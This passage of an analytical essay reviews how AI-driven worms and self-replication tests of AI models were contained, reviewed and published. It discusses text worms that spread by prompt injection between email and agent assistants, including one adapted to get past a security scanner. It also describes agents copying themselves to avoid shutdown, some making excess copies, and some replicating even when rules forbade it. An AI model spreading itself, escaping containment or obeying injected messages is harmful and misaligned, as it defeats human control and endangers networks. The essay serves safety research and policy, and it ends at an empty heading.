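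Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this. Someone who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the flaw affects many companies, and publishes the details later. Companies may have little reason to hurry, because repairs are expensive, so most versions of the norm include a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

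Some researchers preferred to publish the full details of a flaw immediately, arguing that attackers might already know about it and that users deserved a chance to protect themselves. Disclosure deadlines are a compromise with that view, but they work only when somebody can issue a repair and other people install it. The Morris worm spread partly by guessing weak passwords, which no company could have fixed.

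### Evolution on a simulated computer

In late 1989 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to create programs that would copy themselves, mutate and evolve. He first planned to run them on a disconnected personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars across the disk drive and the communications port (Levy, 1992, *Artificial life*). This physical containment, much like a biologist's, could have failed if someone was careless or deliberately carried a copy out, and a worm that kept evolving might have been very hard to eradicate.

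Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested a better approach. Ray could invent a computer that existed only as a simulation and write the organisms in a language that no real machine used. Anyone who took a copy would have a file that did nothing. *The Virtual Computer* (Ray, 1995) compares such programs to the text in a word processor.

The system, called Tierra, first ran in January 1990. Evolution began on that first run, although Ray's advisers had warned that mutations would probably break the programs and that getting them to evolve could take years. Ray had written a single ancestor 80 instructions long, and parasites of only 45 instructions soon evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites overcame it. The containment didn't depend on predicting these developments, which nobody had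 foreseen.

In 1994 Ray proposed running Tierra across the Internet (a plan discussed by the literary scholar Katherine Hayles). In *Containment* (Ray, 1995), he explained that the organisms would move only among computers running the simulator, and that non-evolving software would carry all their messages and limit the traffic. Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project, more outside scrutiny than Shoch and Hupp or Cohen had reported for their own work.

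Ray argued that Tierra's messages would be as harmless as email, because both were just data. Email proved a poor example, because within five years worms such as ILOVEYOU were spreading through attachments that ran when recipients opened them. Ray's organisms were safer than attachments because they could run only inside a simulator, but this still depended on the simulator having no serious flaws.

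### Isolated networks and restricted samples

When researchers need to know how real worms behave on ordinary machines, they use isolated networks instead of an invented language. In the early 2000s, US government agencies funded a shared network called DETER, where researchers could test attacks and defences without endangering the Internet. Isolation is now the normal expectation for such work, including the recent tests of AI-driven worms.

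An isolated network makes accidents less likely but does not stop someone from copying the worm and taking it elsewhere. Antivirus researchers dealt with that risk by restricting who could have samples. Members of CARO, an informal group founded in 1990, shared viruses only with people they trusted to store them safely. They relied on reputation, whereas American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

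This arrangement was quick and needed few resources, but it could shut out newcomers and university researchers with legitimate reasons to study viruses. It also could not keep samples from people who wrote viruses and traded them among themselves. Some collections now let anyone download malicious programs, so restricting exchange does more to limit access to an unreleased worm than to one that is already circulating.

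### The Calgary course

In 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course in which students would write computer viruses. John Aycock, who taught it, and his department argued that future defenders of computers needed to understand how attackers worked. The university admitted only advanced students to the course and had them work in a locked laboratory with no connection to outside networks.

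Antivirus companies objected strongly, and some said they would not hire anyone who had written a virus. They pointed out that students could learn by analysing the tens of thousands of viruses that already existed. They also thought that the course made virus writing look respectable, and that a locked room could not control what students did with their skills after graduating.

The course went ahead, and none of its viruses is known to have escaped. That supports the university's claim that it could contain them, but it is little evidence that students needed to write new ones. The critics had the stronger argument on that point, since students can learn most of the same skills by analysing existing viruses. Their fear about graduates was less convincing, because instructions for writing viruses were already easy to find.

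### Worms that repair machines

The PARC worms did useful work, and people have often suggested using other worms to fix security flaws. The appeal is that a worm could reach machines that nobody was looking after, and GAO found that many sites in 1988 did not install repairs even when they had them. The computer maker NCR once used a self-copying mechanism to upgrade its operating systems, and Cohen designed a virus that would save disk space by compressing files after asking permission.

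Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher then at the University of Hamburg, gathered the objections to beneficial viruses in a 1994 paper, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* The practical objections were that a virus's writer cannot control where it goes or recall it to correct a mistake, and that it may not work properly on machines the writer has never seen. It also uses other people's computing power, and antivirus software cannot easily tell it from a harmful virus. The legal and ethical objections were that changing someone's computer without permission is wrong even if the change is an improvement, and that attackers could adapt the code. Bontchev also argued that an ordinary program could do almost anything useful that a virus could.

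He did not rule out self-copying programs. He described one for network maintenance that would enter only machines whose owners had invited it. This would answer the objection about consent, but the program could not reach neglected machines, which is the main advantage of a repair worm.

The Welchia worm showed in August 2003 that Bontchev's practical worries were justified. It appeared about a week after a harmful worm called Blaster and spread through the same flaw in Microsoft Windows. Welchia removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw, and was programmed to delete itself the following year. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

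A more careful author might have limited the traffic, so Welchia doesn't prove that every repair worm would fail. But any repair worm needs an R well above 1 to overtake a harmful worm that is already spreading, and then any mistake in it spreads just as fast. Automatic updates avoid this problem because each machine gets its repair from the software's maker and passes nothing on. In 2004, Microsoft began strongly encouraging Windows users to turn them on.

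### Why ethics boards often did not review this work

Universities already had ethics boards, but these mainly protected study participants. Under American rules, research involves a human subject if the investigator gets information about a living person by interacting with them or by using identifiable private data. Testing a worm on a test network does neither, so a board could properly decide that the project was outside its remit, even if the worm might harm thousands of people if it escaped.

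Encore, a 2015 study of Internet censorship, showed the same gap. It used the browsers of people visiting ordinary websites to test whether other sites were blocked. Ethics boards at two universities concluded that it was not human-subjects research, although critics feared that it could draw the authorities' attention to visitors in repressive countries. Boards may also lack the technical knowledge to recognize such risks, a problem that *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

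They trace the field's own ethical standards to a dispute in 2009 over botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate a botnet to study it, since the machines belonged to victims who had not consented. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, published by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapted three principles from medical research and added a fourth:

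- **Respect for persons:** seek informed consent where possible, and consider people affected by the research as well as those taking part.
- **Beneficence:** identify the likely harms and benefits, and reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** obey the law, be open about methods and accept responsibility for the results.

The report's main change was to ask whether research could harm people, even if it did not study them. That would cover a self-copying program. But the principles are only guidance, and often no one enforced them until researchers tried to publish.

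### What the conferences require

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so conference reviewers have become the closest thing the field has to a shared ethics board. Two of the four leading security conferences, the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, set these rules for 2026:

| | USENIX Security | IEEE Security and Privacy |
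|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Required, up to a page | Required, but may consist of the word "None" |
| Contents | Who might be affected, possible harms, steps to reduce them, and reasons for doing and publishing the work | Relevant disclosures, including ethics-board decisions on human-subjects research |
| Who checks | All reviewers | Reviewers, who can refer a paper to a research ethics committee |
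| Security flaws | Report on discovery unless there are strong reasons to wait | Report by the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| Code and data | Share at submission or explain why not | Strongly encouraged |

USENIX warned researchers that approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because these boards are not expected to understand security research. It told them to accept that sometimes "the most ethical path is not to do the research". ACM CCS, another of the four, has also emphasized ethical review in recent calls for papers, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*.

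Neither USENIX nor IEEE set specific rules for self-copying programs. The disclosure rules would not help much with a worm that used only flaws companies had already repaired. The pressure to share code could increase the risk, because publishing a worm's code may release the whole replicator. USENIX did let authors withhold material that attackers could use before defences were in place, but authors had to justify withholding it themselves.

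The requirements have also changed from year to year. USENIX first made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected more than 20 per cent of first-round papers, mostly because the section was missing. Some of the 20 researchers they interviewed feared that too many rules would encourage people to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the problem. For 2027, USENIX has made the section optional but strongly encourages it. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and the organizers want them to concentrate on research with new or substantial risks.

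Even a strict reviewer sees a paper only after the experiment is over, as the advisory board did with the H5N1 manuscripts. Researchers have proposed registering studies in advance or creating federated review boards that could look at plans early. Neither USENIX nor IEEE required such a review for 2026 submissions.

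## How has research on AI-driven worms been reviewed, contained and published?

Since 2024, several research teams have built worms that spread with the help of AI. As far as is publicly known, no team needed an outside body's permission to start. The teams chose their own precautions and explained them when they published, much as security conferences ask. The precautions varied, partly because people use "AI worm" to mean two different things.

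### Messages and programs

One kind of AI worm is a written message that spreads between AI assistants. Many people now use assistants that read incoming messages and can send their own. An assistant may treat part of a message as an instruction, and if it then passes the message on, the next assistant may do the same. The message does not have to break into a computer, because the assistants already have permission to read and write.

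The other kind is an AI-driven worm in the strict sense. Like the Morris worm, it breaks into one machine after another, but it uses a language model to choose what to do at each machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. An AI-driven worm can try another approach if one fails.

Researchers who discover a text worm usually know to tell the assistant's makers, who can change how the assistant handles messages. When an AI-driven worm runs an open-weight model on captured machines, no equivalent maker can switch it off. But researchers can describe what an AI-driven worm did without printing any of its code, whereas one printed example of a text worm may be the complete worm.

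### The Toronto experiment

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes the best-documented AI-driven worm. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow released the paper on 2 June 2026. They wanted to know whether an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor could keep a worm spreading without human help. Earlier assessments had suggested such models were not capable enough.

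The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's mix of servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one weakness common in real companies. The researchers started one copy of the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and set up working copies on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network. Copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most.

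The team also wrote that the worm had taken control of 73.8 per cent of the network, and journalists repeated the figure. But the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70 per cent. The 73.8 per cent figure is its share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified.

A reproduction number, R, of about 1.5 would give roughly 20 copies over five generations. The 1.5 figure is only a rough estimate of the worm's R, because the worm ran short of easy targets and each run stopped after a week. R could be much lower on a real company's network, because every machine in the experiment was vulnerable, could reach all the others, and had no antivirus software or other active defence.

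The main runs also skipped the step of running the language model on captured machines. To save equipment, the copies used a shared pool of processors instead, which the researchers acknowledged may have made the spread look faster. In a separate test, the worm installed both itself and the model in 22 of 32 attempts. The team therefore demonstrated the parts of a self-sustaining worm, but not all of them together in one continuous outbreak.

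Even so, the results are strong evidence that small open-weight models can direct a worm. Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies of the worm kept trying machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm also used published warnings to take control of machines through flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

### How the team contained the worm

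On several occasions the worm changed its own code after an attempt had failed. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any barrier inside a machine that the worm might control, so they put all the barriers outside. They used four:

- The system blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it.
- A stand-in for the Internet supplied only files that the team had stored in advance.
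- A further set of blocks isolated the laboratory's own servers.
- A cryptographic check was meant to prevent anyone from accidentally running the worm outside the test system.

Other software monitored these barriers and restored any that failed. The researchers checked the machines directly to see where the worm had spread, rather than relying on the worm's own records.

The cryptographic check resembles built-in containment, since it makes the worm depend on something only the laboratory provides. It also has the weakness that worried the mirror-life group, which is that a safeguard against accidents may not stop someone who has the code and wants to remove the safeguard.

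The team also left out features that would have hidden the worm or made it harder to remove, unless they were strictly necessary to show that the threat was credible. As a result, the worm left obvious traces that security staff could look for. This made the experiment safer, but, as the researchers pointed out, the traces are a poor guide to what a criminal's worm would look like.

The researchers reported that their precautions had been sufficient. They expected later experiments to need more, because models are improving and criminals are likely to become more interested in stealing such worms.

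### Who reviewed the work

The researchers sought guidance from several University of Toronto offices before releasing the paper. They made sure university officials knew how sensitive the experiments were and could help protect the equipment from intruders. They told several Canadian government bodies about the threat and invited other governments to contact them. These conversations influenced the containment, the review before publication, the plans for access to the code and the choice of what to publish.

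The team reported more consultation than most computer-security projects do, but this was not the same as a biosafety committee's approval. The main text does not mention anyone whose permission the team needed before starting, or who could have ordered it to stop. It also does not name the university offices or government bodies consulted. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, was a partner in one of the grants that paid for the work, but the team did not say whether the agency was one of those bodies.

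The researchers themselves concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, coordinated the discussions with the university and the government and wrote the ethics statement. The statement follows the kind of ethics discussion that USENIX asks for, and the team put it before the introduction so that readers would see it first. The team made the paper public while it was still under peer review.

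The team wrote that "new institutional processes had to be designed" for this kind of research. That is understandable, since neither ethics boards nor biosafety committees were set up to review worms. But a process that researchers help design during their own project is unlikely to be as independent as one that already exists.

### What the team published and withheld

The paper gives the results in detail but leaves out parts of the worm's design, most of its tools and some of the experimental data. For each detail, the researchers weighed how much it would help an attacker against how much other researchers needed it to understand the threat.

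The team planned to release the test network and a description of the containment when the paper was formally published. It restricted the worm's code and the full experimental data to its own members. In June, the university was still developing a process for outside researchers to request access, which would require vetting and an agreement on how they would use the material.

Coordinated disclosure would not have been enough, because the worm relied on weak passwords and flaws that were already public. Telling the government made sense because there was no single company to tell.

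### How other teams handled their worms

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that a message could cause an AI email assistant to send it on to other people, whose assistants could repeat the process. They named this text worm Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and said it was working to make its systems more resistant, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

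In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a text worm on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents. The attacks succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials with five language models. The worm spread along chains of up to five agents, but it tended to weaken as the models reworded it. In May, Zha and Wang (2026) reported in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that text worms had spread on three open-source agent programs, and from one program to another.

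| Worm | Where the researchers tested it | Whom they told | What they did with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, 2024 | An email assistant they had written themselves | OpenAI and Google | Published it |
| AgentWorm, 2026 | Unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated private network | OpenClaw's developers | Released a "minimal implementation" but withheld key parts |
| Cross-platform worm, May 2026 | Controlled test systems, with their own accounts and agents | The developers of all three programs | Held it back until fixes are ready or an agreed date arrives |
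| Toronto worm, June 2026 | An isolated virtual network | University offices and Canadian government bodies | Restricted it to the team, with vetted access planned |

All four teams kept their worms away from the public, but in different ways. Zha and Wang connected their agents to Slack and Telegram through accounts they controlled. If these were the ordinary commercial services, containment depended on outside agents being unable to read the messages, which would not have been necessary on an isolated network.

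Zhang and colleagues are less clear about publication. In their ethics statement, they promise to settle the exact scope of any release with OpenClaw's developers after the developers have dealt with the problem. Yet their introduction links to a minimal implementation and the materials needed to reproduce the work. The promise and the link could be consistent if the linked files leave out the dangerous parts, but the researchers do not say whether this is the case.

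They also adapted their worm to a second program, Hermes Agent, whose security scanner had blocked the original versions. The adapted worm succeeded in 57 per cent of trials. The ethics statement mentions telling OpenClaw's developers but not Hermes's. Zhang and colleagues judged that their research did not need an ethics board's review because it involved no human subjects, which is probably correct under the usual rules. The ethics section of the cross-platform paper does not mention a board.

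Zha and Wang withheld the most. They left out the names of the three programs, the text of the worm and the exact places where it could persist, so outsiders cannot check much. One of the main findings was that agents followed the worm's instructions more often when it reached them by one route than by another, but the paper gives the rates only as "high" and "lower". In another test, the worm succeeded 100 per cent of the time with two language models, but the paper does not give the number of trials.

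Zha and Wang also used an automated search to find text that would still work after an AI model had summarized or reworded it. Rewording had been one of the natural limits on text worms, so this work made the replicator better at spreading. In biology, an experiment intended to make a dangerous virus more transmissible would prompt a special review. Zha and Wang had a defensive aim, to learn whether rewording was enough protection, but nobody outside the project is known to have assessed the plan first.

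### Whether anyone should build them

The outside experts whom journalists interviewed about the Toronto worm mostly discussed how worried companies should be and said little about whether the team should have built it. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported that Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit institute for AI security, considered the worm a wake-up call comparable to the Morris worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, called it a warning sign but noted that real companies have monitoring and other obstacles that the test network lacked.

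Some programmers were more critical in online discussions. They compared the project to gain-of-function research on viruses, or argued that it was already obvious someone could build such a worm. Others replied that suspecting something is different from measuring it.

The reply is convincing but limited. Specialists had disagreed about whether small open-weight models were capable enough to direct a worm. The answer affects policy because, if only the largest closed models could direct one, their developers could do much of the work of prevention. The Toronto results suggest that small open-weight models are capable enough, and that the developers of closed models therefore cannot do much of that work.

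But the experiment was less useful for deciding how to defend a network. The researchers sensibly recommended dividing networks into separate sections, checking every request for access and repairing flaws faster, but they did not run the worm against these measures. More runs on a defended network could have shown which measures reduced R and by how much. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, also warned that real networks are messier than a laboratory's and harder for a worm to spread through.

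Zhang and colleagues tested defences, and their results show how building a worm can help developers protect against one. Written safety instructions reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent at best. Blocking the agents from running unapproved commands stopped the worm from doing harm on a machine but not from spreading to others. Confining the agent's tools to a temporary workspace stopped the spread completely. OpenClaw already offered that setting, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the team could read had it turned on. Developers can make the setting the default.

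People who defend this research often argue that attackers are working on the same thing. Mike Wilkes, another security executive quoted by TechTarget, said it was safe to presume so. That may well be true, but it is a presumption, and attackers who are already trying an idea can still benefit from learning that it works. Redaction can hide a worm's design but not the fact that a small model was good enough to run it. Air and colleagues had published their own tests of AI agents copying models between machines a month earlier, so the Toronto team was not the only one whose results could encourage attackers.

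How much a published worm would help attackers depends on what they currently lack. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. Both groups broadly agreed that the hardest part of making a highly destructive worm is finding a way to take over widely used software without any action by its users. They judged the other tasks much easier, often by a factor of ten or more. On this view, papers about how to coordinate a worm give attackers little help with the hardest part.

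The Toronto worm partly avoids that difficulty, because it looks for whatever known weakness each machine has. But it took days to reach 17 machines, much slower than WannaCry, a worm that used one very powerful flaw to spread around the world within hours in 2017. O'Reilly added that moving large model files around a network creates unusual traffic, which security staff could notice. This advantage for defenders will shrink as capable models get smaller. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from spreading between connected gadgets like a worm, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

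Academic incentives in this field also reward researchers for building a more capable replicator each time. Each of the three 2026 papers presents its worm as capable of something that earlier worms were not. Zhang and colleagues criticized Morris II for running in a simplified setting, Zha and Wang criticized previous worms for being tied to one platform, and the Toronto team stressed that text worms do not break into machines. Such comparisons are a normal way to explain why research is new.

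Publicity can also exaggerate what a study found. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* quotes Papernot as saying that "no system is immune to this threat". The experiment cannot support such a broad claim, because the team had given every machine a weakness. Papernot also said that sharing the findings was a first step towards getting researchers, companies and policymakers to act quickly, which is a reasonable argument for publishing the results but not the code.

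Building the Toronto worm was defensible because the team used it to answer a disputed question and took containment seriously. A second, more capable worm would be harder to justify unless researchers used it to test defences or to answer another question that they could not answer with existing worms.

### Proposals for redaction, access and containment

The Toronto team proposed shared standards for deciding what to redact and who may see the rest, and suggested borrowing from dual-use review in biology and coordinated disclosure in software. Each team now sets its own rules, and a team that wants credit for a striking result has a reason to reveal more than it should. A team with weak results could also use redaction to hide their weakness.

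Vetted access would let independent researchers check what the public version leaves out, but every person who receives the code is another possible source of a leak. A university could lose control of the code, just as an intelligence agency lost control of its attack tools. Halstead and Righetti describe how tools developed by the US National Security Agency became public in April 2017. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused roughly $11 billion in damage together.

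Letting approved researchers run experiments on the Toronto system and take away only the results would be safer than giving them the code. Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar for sensitive data on pathogens. This arrangement would be less convenient and would require the university to maintain the system, but there would be fewer copies to protect.

The team's most specific proposal is for experts to peer-review containment plans separately from the scientific results, with minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring the experiment and stopping it in an emergency. Separate review is a good idea because the two judgements require different skills. A conference reviewer may be able to tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion without knowing whether its network was secure. An experiment can also be dangerous to run even if its results are not interesting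 enough to publish.

The proposal does not specify when the review would happen. A review at paper submission would come after the period of greatest danger, as the conferences' ethics checks do. To cover that period, reviewers would have to approve the containment before the first run, and again before any change that made the worm better at spreading or hiding. They would also need the authority to block the work itself, whereas ordinary peer reviewers can block only its publication.

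The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so nobody could be sure that every copy would respond to a stop message like the one at Xerox PARC. The emergency stop would have to work from outside the worm, by shutting down the virtual machines or cutting their connections. Reviewers could ask the researchers to demonstrate the stop on a harmless program before starting the worm.

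## How have tests of AI models copying themselves been run, and what did they find?

The Toronto team left a worm running and measured how far it spread. Other researchers have asked AI models to set up a working copy of themselves or of another model. Success rates in these tests range from 0 to 90 per cent, partly because the models differed in skill and the researchers gave them very different amounts of help.

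A model will copy itself outside a test only if it has the ability, the inclination and the opportunity. Ability means it can make a working copy when given the task and the necessary access. Inclination means it would try without being told to. Opportunity means it can reach a set of model weights and a poorly protected machine powerful enough to run them, and can stay on that machine without being removed. Most published tests measure ability. The researchers supply the instruction and much of the opportunity, so the success rate in a test is not the probability that a model would escape.

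### The first tests

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an early set of tests of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The 12 tasks were steps a model might need to take to survive and spread by itself, such as setting up an open-weight model on a server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, which was good evidence that models of that time could not carry out the whole process.

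Late the following year, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported much higher success rates. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They avoided closed models because a "copy" of one would still depend on its developer's server. They put each model in software that let it plan and use a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same device, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if the model produced a separate copy that had the same functions and kept running. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten.

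An early reply, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, answered "yes and no" to whether this was concerning, and pointed to gaps in the statistics. Each model had only ten trials, so Qwen's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, and Llama's from about 19 to 81 per cent. Chance alone might explain the difference.

A more serious problem is that the task was easy and amounted to installing a program. The agent started in a folder that held its own weights and software, on a machine with enough computing power to run two copies. It did not have to get past any security or find another computer.

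Still, the models of late 2024 sometimes failed at the task. In three trials Llama did not work out how to make a copy, for example because it did not account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model by mistake. Neither model ever refused the instruction. The study showed that two freely available models could often complete the installation step, which is necessary but far from sufficient for replication.

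Pan and colleagues also wrote that the systems could use replication to avoid shutdown. In that experiment, code the researchers had added detected the shutdown and prompted the agent to copy itself first. Because the agent was following an instruction, the result is evidence about its ability and gives no sign that the model wanted to survive.

The team first ran the experiment on two computers connected by a local network, and a copy started working on the second. The researchers moved to an isolated device with extra protection only after that, because of the possible security implications. A biosafety committee would have expected the stricter containment before the first attempt.

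### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests with 86 tasks in 20 families. RepliBench divides replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running for a long time.

AISI tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when AISI counted only the hardest tasks. The models did badly at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

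One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of meeting it. The standard may be appropriate for a task that a model can repeat without being noticed, but a real company might block an applicant who failed its identity check several times.

It is also hard to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole process from its scores on separate tasks. Suppose replication takes four independent steps and a model has a 60 per cent chance of success on each try. With one try at each step, it finishes 13 per cent of the time. With up to three tries at each, it finishes 77 per cent of the time. The chance of finishing therefore depends heavily on how often a model notices a mistake and gets another try, which tests of single steps may not show.

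Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It based this judgement on models from 2025, and later tests have used stronger ones.

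### Copying as a way to finish another job

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory described tests in which the instructions did not mention copying. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and had to keep that service available. An automated process repeatedly shut down running copies to save resources. The agent could start new ones with the cluster's ordinary management tools, without breaking into anything.

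The laboratory recorded whether the agent noticed the losses, decided to counter them, started at least one new copy, and finally set up a separate service that the process would leave alone. Only the last step completed the task. Results for six of the 21 model variants show how far apart the steps were:

| Model | Started a new copy | Set up a separate service | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
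| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 variants never completed the task, including Qwen2.5 72B, which had copied itself in nine of ten trials at Fudan. It usually started new copies, but it put them in the service that was already losing copies. Whether this model "can replicate itself" therefore depends almost entirely on what the tester counts as replication.

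The last column needs some caution. It gives 0 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B, yet the laboratory also published part of a run in which that model repeatedly asked for nine copies. The models were also fairly old. The laboratory tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for other risks, but none appears in these results.

This experiment comes closer to measuring whether agents are inclined to copy themselves, because the agents chose copying as a way to reach a goal. But copying was a sensible way to reach that goal, and a human engineer would probably have done the same. It is more worrying that some agents made excess copies by creating more services after they had solved the problem, apparently because they did not check whether their earlier attempt had worked. Such carelessness could increase the number of copies even if the agents had no inclination to spread.

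An earlier version of the experiment, in 2025, had agents handle changing demand for a service. Ability did not predict behaviour well, since some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability made far too many copies. Scarce resources made some models copy less, but the threat of a shutdown could make them try copying again even when the rules forbade it.

The laboratory does not describe any isolation measures alongside the 2026 results, and refers to the 2025 report for the technical set-up.

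### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues' May 2026 study required AI agents to break into another machine, a step the Fudan and Shanghai tests had left out. They did the work for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Each agent had to find a flaw in a target machine, get in, and start a model there with a copy of the agent's software and instructions. The researchers used four kinds of flaw.

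The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B successfully copied its own weights in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. The newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33 per cent. Agents using closed models could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the best rate a year earlier had been 6 per cent. Palisade attributed the increase to better hacking and coding and expected it to continue.

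A copy could go on to attack another machine, so the study met the strict test of replication, in which a copy must be able to help produce more copies. But the 81 per cent applies only to the first step, in which Opus installs Qwen. Qwen then has to make the next copy, and it is much worse at this.

If each copy tries *n* suitable machines and succeeds on a fraction *p* of them, the reproduction number, R, is *np*. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to try more than three vulnerable machines for the number of copies to grow. At Qwen3.5-122B's rates, it would have to try between about 6 and 17. The success rates don't measure whether copies could find that many machines, which depends on the network.

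Critics objected that real networks are harder to enter. Live in the Future, a technology blog, pointed out that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, that every target had hardware able to run a model, and that the researchers' software approved the agents' commands automatically. The researchers had also told the agents to replicate. These are fair reasons for caution about the 81 per cent figure. But if the older and newer models faced the same targets, these conditions do not explain the increase over the year, so the study is better evidence of a trend than of the present danger to a well-run company.

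Palisade released its full source code and the transcripts of its experiments so that others could check them, according to Demystify (2026), a small website that covers AI. A month later, the Toronto team restricted its code to its own members. Openness helps because people often dispute whether the model or the researchers' software did the difficult work in these tests, and outsiders can settle that only by examining the code and transcripts.

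The drawback is that such software may become more dangerous over time, because anyone who has it can connect it to a better model. Redacted transcripts might have been enough for most of the checking, and Palisade could then have given the code to other researchers on request.

### Televisions and ovens

The targets in Palisade's tests had powerful processors, which few household devices have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) describes three main experiments on whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

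In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar types of hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types.

The second tested whether cheap devices could run a model at all. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out one round of copying would take about three days, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies would take days to double.

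The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread between machines. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall as a precaution, and started the worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

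Zhou and Freeman predicted that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate, and they called this a rough estimate. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which a small model did so. The prediction may still come true, and models often gain an ability before anyone tests for it.

The tests also showed that experience could pass between generations. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Because notes, unlike copied weights, can change from one copy to the next, an R measured in the first generation could be too low for later ones.

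### The objections to Anthropic's study

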